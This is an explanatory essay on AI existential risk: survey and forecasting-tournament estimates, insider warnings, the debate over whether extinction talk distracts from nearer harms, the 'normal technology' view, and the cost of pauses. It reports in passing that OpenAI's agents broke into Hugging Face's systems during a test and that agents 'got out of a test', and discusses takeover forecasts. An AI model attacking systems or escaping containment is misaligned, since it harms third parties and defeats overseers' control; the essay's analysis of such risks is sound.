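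Who answers matters at least as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. The organisers also added a parenthesis about AI development going "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable.

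AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on this risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. The least worried tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who learn them, or people who are already worried may seek them out. Still, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though people can agree with that whatever probability they give to catastrophe.

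### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists in several dangers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. From June to October, 169 participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for persuading others.

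The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The relative gap was smaller for a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which specialists put at 12 percent and superforecasters at about 2 percent. Some forecasters doubted that machines would bother to hunt down everyone in remote places, which is one reason extinction seemed much less likely than mass death.

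The debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence for what they already thought, with little risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

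Some participants blamed the format. One said that forecasters had to spread their attention over dozens of questions instead of concentrating on a few central disagreements. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The specialists were also unusual in that 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

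The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group in April and May 2023, made up of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, according to its account of the project. The median worried participant gave a 32 percent chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1 percent. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, since their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would by then have led to a very bad outcome, such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery.

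### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

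Over all 38 questions, which included energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. People's accuracy on these questions also had no clear connection with how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. The results therefore don't show that the specialists are also right about extinction.

The mistakes about AI still make the superforecasters' low estimate less credible. In a follow-up, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI when asked to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. Their low estimate therefore depended partly on expecting slow progress, and progress has not been slow. But the higher estimate was still only about 1 percent, so faster progress alone doesn't close the gap with the worried group.

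Superforecasters are no longer consistently more cautious than experts about what AI will do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in spring 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, experts on the same panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

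| Median expert's estimate | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, which comes close to making people redundant. The fivefold difference by 2100 is therefore one of the few estimates of how much more dangerous the world would be if people were redundant, but it doesn't show that redundancy itself would be the cause. Machines that could do everybody's job could also design plagues and run wars, and the forecasters' main explanation was that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

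A disaster that killed one person in ten would be the worst in modern history, but about 90 percent of humanity would survive. The experts' 10 percent is not an estimate of extinction, and headlines that present it as one make it sound several times more alarming than it is.

### What insiders say

In September 2026, much higher estimates reached a very large audience. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* notes that he also said the company was trying its best.

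Hubinger's figure is far more alarming than a similar one for the whole century, since it amounts to a little over 1 percent a year when spread evenly over ten years. It is also about death, unlike the researchers' survey. He didn't explain in the post how he arrived at it, so readers can't check the steps as they can with Carlsmith's.

Other well-known estimates measure different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction, Musk's estimate of up to 20 percent, and Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. At the extremes, Yann LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 percent and Roman Yampolskiy above 99.9 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader catastrophe, depending on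 who gives the estimate.

Christiano has been unusually clear about the difference between most people dying and humanity damaging its future. In April 2023 he gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 20 percent chance that most people would die in that time. Just over half of the 20 percent came from an AI takeover. News reports mostly used the larger figure, rounded to a 50 percent chance of "doom". The 20 percent is about as close as anybody has come to directly estimating how likely elimination is once machines have made people redundant, although he didn't say that people would die because they were redundant.

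His warnings have since become more urgent. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and that "most people could die". In November, he warned of a takeover within three years and put the chance of one in the next year alone at about 10 percent, as Constantin reported.

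In 2024 Hinton explained that his own impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but that he quoted 10 to 20 percent because other well-informed people were less worried. This humility is sensible, but if several experts adjust their numbers towards one another's, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some opinions have been counted more than once.

According to Axios, people in AI laboratories can use a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to mean that they are very uncertain about a technology without precedent, while outsiders hear a safety warning. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is partly unfair, because engineers can base a figure for aircraft on millions of flights, but passengers would not feel better if they learned that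 the head of safety was just very unsure.

### Nobody has a track record

People trust weather forecasters because they can check the forecasts against the weather. A forecaster's 10 percent forecasts are accurate if it rains on about a tenth of the days they cover. Nobody can check estimates of the chance of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened, could happen only once, and would leave nobody to check them.

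Even waiting until 2100 would settle very little. If the AI specialists in the tournament were right, humanity had a 97 percent chance of not being wiped out by AI. If the superforecasters were right, the chance was 99.62 percent. Someone who began with no idea which group to believe, and saw humanity survive the century, should then trust the superforecasters with a probability of

0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7 percent

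That is hardly more than a coin toss. Forecasts of a high risk over a short period are easier to test. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of takeover every year implies only a 35 percent chance that ten years will pass without one.

The tournament's organisers tried to work around the problem by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates for every kind of extinction. They may have had better judgment generally, but people who are good at guessing what others think could also be more likely to dislike unusual conclusions.

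People also struggle to express very small chances. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction was 5 percent if people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. The examples shown with the question also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Specialists and superforecasters are probably more consistent. A participant in the institute's online discussion of the results asked how much more, which was a fair question because nobody had run the same test on them. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, cautioned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit such forecasts well.

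The estimates still show that concern about extinction is common among people who know the technology, and that very confident answers in either direction are in the minority. They also make disagreements easier to locate. Two people who differ over Carlsmith's third step, for example, can argue about alignment rather than the overall chance of catastrophe. Forecasts of smaller disasters can also be checked against what happens. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They thought that if such an event happened, it was as likely as not to come by 2035.

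A government can't use any of these methods to determine whether the true risk of extinction is 1 percent or 10 percent. If a law makes sense only at 10 percent, the case for it depends on a judgment that surveys can't provide.

### What the public thinks

About two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll that Giella reported in December 2026. The poll shows that the idea has become common, but it doesn't measure how likely people think it is, because "moderate" has no fixed meaning. One person might use the word for a 1 percent chance, because the loss would be so great, and another for a one in three chance.

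More people seem to worry about AI taking jobs than about it causing extinction. In June 2025, 43 percent of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The two months between the polls don't explain the difference, but the polls also used different wording and samples.

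The public is less worried than the experts about some disasters. On the 2026 panel, ordinary people put the chance of an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage at 35 percent, about half the superforecasters' figure. So someone can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity and still expect fewer serious accidents than a specialist does.

People can agree that AI is a risk without making it a priority. Someone can rate AI, nuclear war and a pandemic as moderate risks, then vote on the price of food. Asking people to name the country's most important problem is a better test of priorities, and in 2025 hardly anyone told Gallup that it was AI. Opposition to AI has since grown, but Axios observes that Americans were turning against it over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

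People can give a risk high priority even when they think it is unlikely. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although they thought it had less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these dangers, they put nuclear war first.

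## Do warnings of extinction distract from nearer harms?

Some critics of the warning think AI is already dangerous. They object that talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms from AI, which already occur or don't require superintelligence, such as job loss, fraud, bias and surveillance.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues made this objection in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), three days after the pause letter appeared. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, in support. They complained that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies exploited workers, took other people's data without permission, spread synthetic media and concentrated power. They also thought that describing machines as minds shifted blame from the people who build them. They wanted laws requiring companies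 to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

That June, Nature's editors argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They thought the idea also let executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

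The objection combines three claims about warnings of extinction, namely that they distract from nearer harms, that they work as advertising, and that they lead to rules that suit the largest companies. Any of these could be true without the others.

Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter included questions about propaganda and lost jobs, and they themselves welcomed its proposal for watermarks. But they were right that it proposed nothing to help the people who filter violent material for AI companies, or the artists whose work the companies had used.

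### Is there only so much attention?

Warnings of extinction can take time from nearer harms, since a legislator can't spend the same hour on superintelligence and fraud, but they can also increase the total attention given to AI. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a month on AI, all about nearer harms. After a warning of extinction makes AI a bigger story, it runs 30, half of them about extinction. Nearer harms now get 15 articles instead of ten, but only half of the coverage instead of all of it. A critic who looks at the share and a defender who looks at the number will disagree about whether the warning was a distraction.

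In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues looked for signs of distraction and found few. They point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023), which found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as the extinction warning spread, and that AI ethics organisations still received funding. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

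This evidence makes a large distraction unlikely, at least up to 2024. It can't show what would have happened without the warning, because organisations that kept their funding might otherwise have received more. Swoboda and colleagues concede that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. They compare it to a climate summit, which naturally puts global warming ahead of habitat loss. But governments hold separate summits on biodiversity, so the comparison is reassuring only if nearer harms from AI get meetings that are as important.

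A committee of Britain's House of Lords considered both kinds of danger. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. But it still thought a catastrophe possible, and noted that nobody had early-warning indicators for one. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which describes the committee's views, adds that the usual list of immediate harms leaves out much that matters in poorer countries.

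Experts on AI don't divide neatly into two camps either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5 percent. Someone might worry about these three dangers whether or not they expect a superintelligence.

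Attention also comes in bursts. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked popular discourse" in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and a resignation at Anthropic. By Sinha's count, this has happened at least once a year since the pause letter. A month of alarm could do real damage mainly if legislators are writing a law at the time.

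Companies had reasons to neglect nearer harms long before warnings of extinction were in the news. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper. She said the company had fired her, and the company said it had accepted her resignation. The dispute was about criticism of a product Google was developing and did not depend on warnings of extinction.

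In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied that Nature's editorial had neglected the consequences of being wrong. Price developed the point in *Big bang, low bar*. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so calling the danger speculative is no reason to stop discussing it. But how a government should divide its money also depends on how much each dollar would reduce the danger, and it is usually easier to tell whether money has reduced fraud than whether it has reduced the risk of extinction.

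### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction draw the public's attention away from nearer harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

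Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential threats differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
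| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three or four p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

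If the headlines had distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the eight comparisons concern those ratings. Ratings rose in seven of the eight, though often by too little to be meaningful. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It just missed the threshold and didn't recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. People in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

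The experiments don't settle whether warnings of extinction distract people who have to choose between causes. A reader can become more worried about catastrophe without lowering their rating of any other risk, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to one cause has a million less for the rest. Participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, and years of such headlines might affect them differently. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

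Worrying about a risk is also different from supporting a law. The second experiment asked about support for AI policies, but the main article reports only how people judged the risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to the political question by testing messages. They argue that extinction is a poor way to involve the public because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They found that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

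Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to get the public involved in AI policy, so they had practical reasons to want a message that works. If they are right, someone who fears extinction should talk about nearer harms more, which is roughly what Sanders does. But a voter won over by a speech about lost jobs may support retraining or a tax on AI companies and see no reason to ban superintelligence.

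### Who gains from the alarm?

The suspicion that AI companies use warnings of extinction as publicity dates to at least 2023, when The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* argued that the industry had "commercial incentives to manufacture fear". Emily Bender thinks the marketing began much earlier, with the term "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term to a 1950s grant proposal whose writers needed a name that would cover very different projects and appeal to a funder. She thinks it still makes chess programs, translation software and chatbots sound like one technology.

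Funding for generative AI did soar as the warnings spread, growing nearly eightfold in the year after 2022 to $25.2 billion, according to Swoboda and colleagues. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at the same time. That is more plausible than investors putting in billions because of a sentence about extinction, though the sentence may have contributed a little.

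The warning seems to have failed as advertising to the public. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that executives told people for years that AI might replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. A company that wanted only to sell software would be unlikely to compare it to nuclear war. But a start-up that needs investors more than popularity might accept alarming the public in order to attract them.

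The suspicion about self-serving rules is easier to test, because companies have had to take positions on actual laws. A Techdirt commentary explains the worry using the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. People demanded action on privacy, and many of the proposals gave Facebook, rather than users, more control over users' data. In the same way, people frightened of AI might ask the largest AI companies to guard it.

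Sam Altman's conduct in May 2023 gave critics good reason for suspicion. He told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days. Time magazine then reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the act.

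The California bill that Newsom vetoed is a better test of why company leaders warned of extinction. It applied to very expensive models, so most of its duties would have fallen on the largest companies. Leaders who meant the warning as a request for regulation should have welcomed the bill, while any who wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals might have preferred a different one. OpenAI opposed it, Google and Meta objected too, and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

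The companies that issued the same warning disagreed about the bill, so they probably had no common plan to capture regulation. OpenAI's record fits a more ordinary explanation, that companies like the idea of regulation more than specific rules. A law can still favour big companies that did not ask for it, and some smaller firms also opposed the bill because they feared it would stop large companies from releasing models that others could build on.

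Industry leaders have since signed a more specific statement, which asks the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted it and says the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Asking for the option to slow down, like signing the 2023 sentence about extinction, does not require them to give anything up.

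Nature's complaint that executives dominate the conversation has some merit, but critics of the industry may have contributed to this by not taking part. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that much of the political left has hated and mocked AI and ignored what it might soon do. Sanders is an obvious exception. People who insist that AI doesn't work will have trouble getting others to listen to their views on who should control it once it does.

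### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

Someone can take AI seriously without expecting a superintelligence to overwhelm society. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

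They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because somebody has to turn a new method into a product and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around production lines, which is partly why nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first power station and a clear gain in productivity. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when about 40 percent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

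Safety concerns slow adoption further, because hospitals become careful about what they buy after a few failures. For example, the health-software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

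Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will make human work worthless. They predict that when machines take over a task, its price will fall and people will move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Economists who model full automation deny that such tasks will always exist, and this prediction doesn't refute them.

For dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered plagues, they prefer resilience, which means making society harder to damage, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA or paying people to report flaws in software. The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. They argue that such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that a society that relies on them is badly exposed once a model leaks. If AI turns out to be normal, they think drastic restrictions would make its ordinary harms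 worse, above all inequality.

### The argument in 2026

The essay's forecast about work has held up fairly well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the American journalist Derek Thompson agreed that the effects on employment so far looked like those of an ordinary technology. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, said in a November 2026 talk that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The talk was about how people use the technology, not how capable it is.

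Thompson disagreed about safety, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded an important part of this. Slow adoption protects workers, but it doesn't protect anyone from an attacker, who doesn't have to retrain staff or redesign a factory. They accepted that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the first internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk.

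They still opposed what they call extraordinary intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what other people do with their tools, or relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. Their main practical objection is that rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions delay them only briefly. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone. But a few months may still help if hospitals and software companies use the time to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders such a head start.

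The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with their view. In the original essay they wrote that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, not developing it. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer had used them. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have prevented the attack. Better defences at Hugging Face might have, so the incident weakens their claim about where risks arise more than their case for resilience.

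Their argument is now more openly conditional. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers that the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern of the past, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, but that he was not very worried about that possibility. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research group whose work includes looking for early signs of such a break. They expect AI to go on improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between work that is easy to check and open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

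*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. The condition Narayanan named is more useful, because both sides can watch for it. If AI agents start to do open-ended research as well as people, past technologies will be a much poorer guide to AI, and the argument for restricting it in advance will be stronger.

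### Small harms that add up

Several researchers think the choice between nearer harms and catastrophe is partly false. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken a society over many years, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. The harms that worry Gebru and colleagues would then help cause the catastrophe.

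The danger depends on how closely the harms are connected. Suppose that the power grid, the payment system and the telephone network each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

If all three systems rely on one AI model, a single flaw could stop them together, and the chance of that might be close to 1 in 100 (an illustrative figure). Society would be far more fragile, even though each system would be no worse on its own.

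*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that today's AI could worsen other existential dangers without being one itself. For example, false reports that spread quickly during a nuclear crisis would give leaders less reason to believe a denial. This could happen even if machines didn't think for themselves and nobody had lost their job.

Even if harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, not every nearer harm makes extinction more likely. A biased hiring program treats applicants unjustly, which is reason enough to stop it, but any link between it and extinction would be long and doubtful. Harm can also lead to repair, as when a bank tightens its security after a fraud. The catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes would require damage to build up faster than people repair it, and nobody has measured whether it does. The idea is most convincing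 for harms that weaken the institutions people rely on to repair damage, such as a free press or a competent civil service.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who study the ethics of technology, suggested in 2023 that people should assess a risk separately from its politics. For example, biologists and computer scientists should judge whether AI could help someone make a virus, and the danger of that virus doesn't depend on whether talking about it helps OpenAI. Sætra and Danaher worried that if the two communities kept fighting, governments might end up managing neither kind of risk. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted people to discuss present harms and catastrophic ones together.

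### A duty to report and a ban on release

A duty to report incidents would serve both concerns. Suppose a company had to tell a regulator within three days when its AI system caused serious harm or acted outside the limits set for it. One report might describe a benefits system that wrongly cut off 400 families, and another, agents that got out of a test. For either report, the regulator would need access to records, staff who understand the systems, and the power to ask questions. Kapoor and Narayanan name transparency and auditing among the measures that people on both sides already accept, and Gebru and colleagues asked for transparency in 2023.

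The two concerns start to diverge when lawmakers have to define an incident. If the law covers only events that kill dozens of people or cost a billion dollars, it will exclude what happened to the 400 families. If it covers every wrong answer, the regulator might receive a million reports a year. At ten minutes each, reading them would occupy about 90 people full time, and the report about the escaped agents might sit unread for months. A sensible law would probably set separate thresholds for people wrongly harmed and for systems that evade control, since an escape can matter even when nobody is hurt.

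Engineers' time is limited too. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which may make today's models fairer but do little to stop a future system from seeking power. A company with 50 safety engineers has to decide how many to assign to each problem, even if its executives say they care about both.

The concerns conflict more seriously over models that anyone can download and run. A public hospital might run such a model on its own computers so patients' records never leave the building. If the same model could help someone design a plague, a person worried about extinction would want to ban its release. The hospital would then have to buy from one of a few approved companies, which could raise their prices and would learn more about the hospital's work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions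 concentrate the market, and Gebru and colleagues listed concentrated power among the harms already happening.

The conflict also divides people who fear elimination. A ban on release would make it harder for terrorists to get a dangerous model, but it would strengthen the few owners whom Harari and Sanders want to restrain. The ban seems the better choice for a model that could help someone kill millions, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. If a model is only very useful, the greater danger may be that a handful of companies own all the good ones, and those companies could also be hard to dislodge.

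## Which rules does the fear justify?

A rule that addresses one part of the warning may not address the rest. A tax on AI companies that funded an income for every adult would support people no employer wanted, but it would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's computers. Better security on those computers would not help a clerk who lost their job to a safe, obedient machine.

If the problem is redundancy, the obvious remedies are income and ownership. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a bill that Sanders introduced in June 2026, three months before his bill on superintelligence. The June bill would put a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and place the shares in a public fund. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The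 fund would hold about $20,000 of shares per person, so the payment assumes an annual return of roughly 5 percent. Nobody could live on that payment, but it would grow if AI companies came to earn much of what workers earn now. One policy analyst called the idea "nutty", and others predicted that companies would move abroad.

A person could support this fund while thinking the fear of killer machines is nonsense. The fund might even hinder a ban, because a government that owned half of the AI companies and paid its voters from their profits would lose money whenever it told them to stop.

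Disempowerment calls for rules about who makes decisions. Since 2018 European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions that a machine makes alone. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such rules can have little effect if people lack the time to review what the machine decides. An official who must approve 400 automated benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will approve nearly all of them. For the right to be useful, the law would also have to limit the official's caseload and let the official overrule the machine without having to justify it to a manager.

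To guard against elimination, people propose testing, containment, licences, pauses and bans. Testers check whether a model can help someone design a virus, and containment keeps the model off the internet while they do. Licensing lets a government refuse permission for a model. Which of these measures would help depends on who would do the killing. Testing might catch a model with its own aims or one a terrorist could use, but a model that perfectly obeyed a murderous owner would pass most tests.

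### What a 1 percent chance is worth

Sanders's "safe than sorry" reasoning holds that a small chance of disaster justifies strong action. The Stanford economist Charles Jones put numbers on that reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), using the value that American regulators assign to a statistical life, about $10 million. Economists get such figures mainly from wages. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work, together they want $10 million for one expected death.

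On that figure, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 a person

This is more than the entire annual output of the United States, which is about $90,000 a person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to 5 to 6 percent of annual output. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when he estimates the country gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His calculation counts only people alive now, so one can accept it without caring about distant generations.

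But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and no law would do that. The table uses two estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament to show the value of removing a tenth of the risk. It doesn't account for the many people alive today who will have died of something else by 2100.

| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Value of removing a tenth of it, per American | The same, per year until 2100 |
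|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | $3,800 | about $50 |
| 3% (median AI specialist) | $30,000 | about $400 |

Suppose a long pause lowered output by 1 percent. That would cost each American about $900 a year, so on these figures the pause wouldn't be worth it even to someone who accepted the specialists' estimate of a 3 percent risk of extinction. If the pause instead halved that risk, it would be worth about $2,000 a year, well above its cost. The argument over a pause is therefore at least as much about whether it would work as about how likely extinction is.

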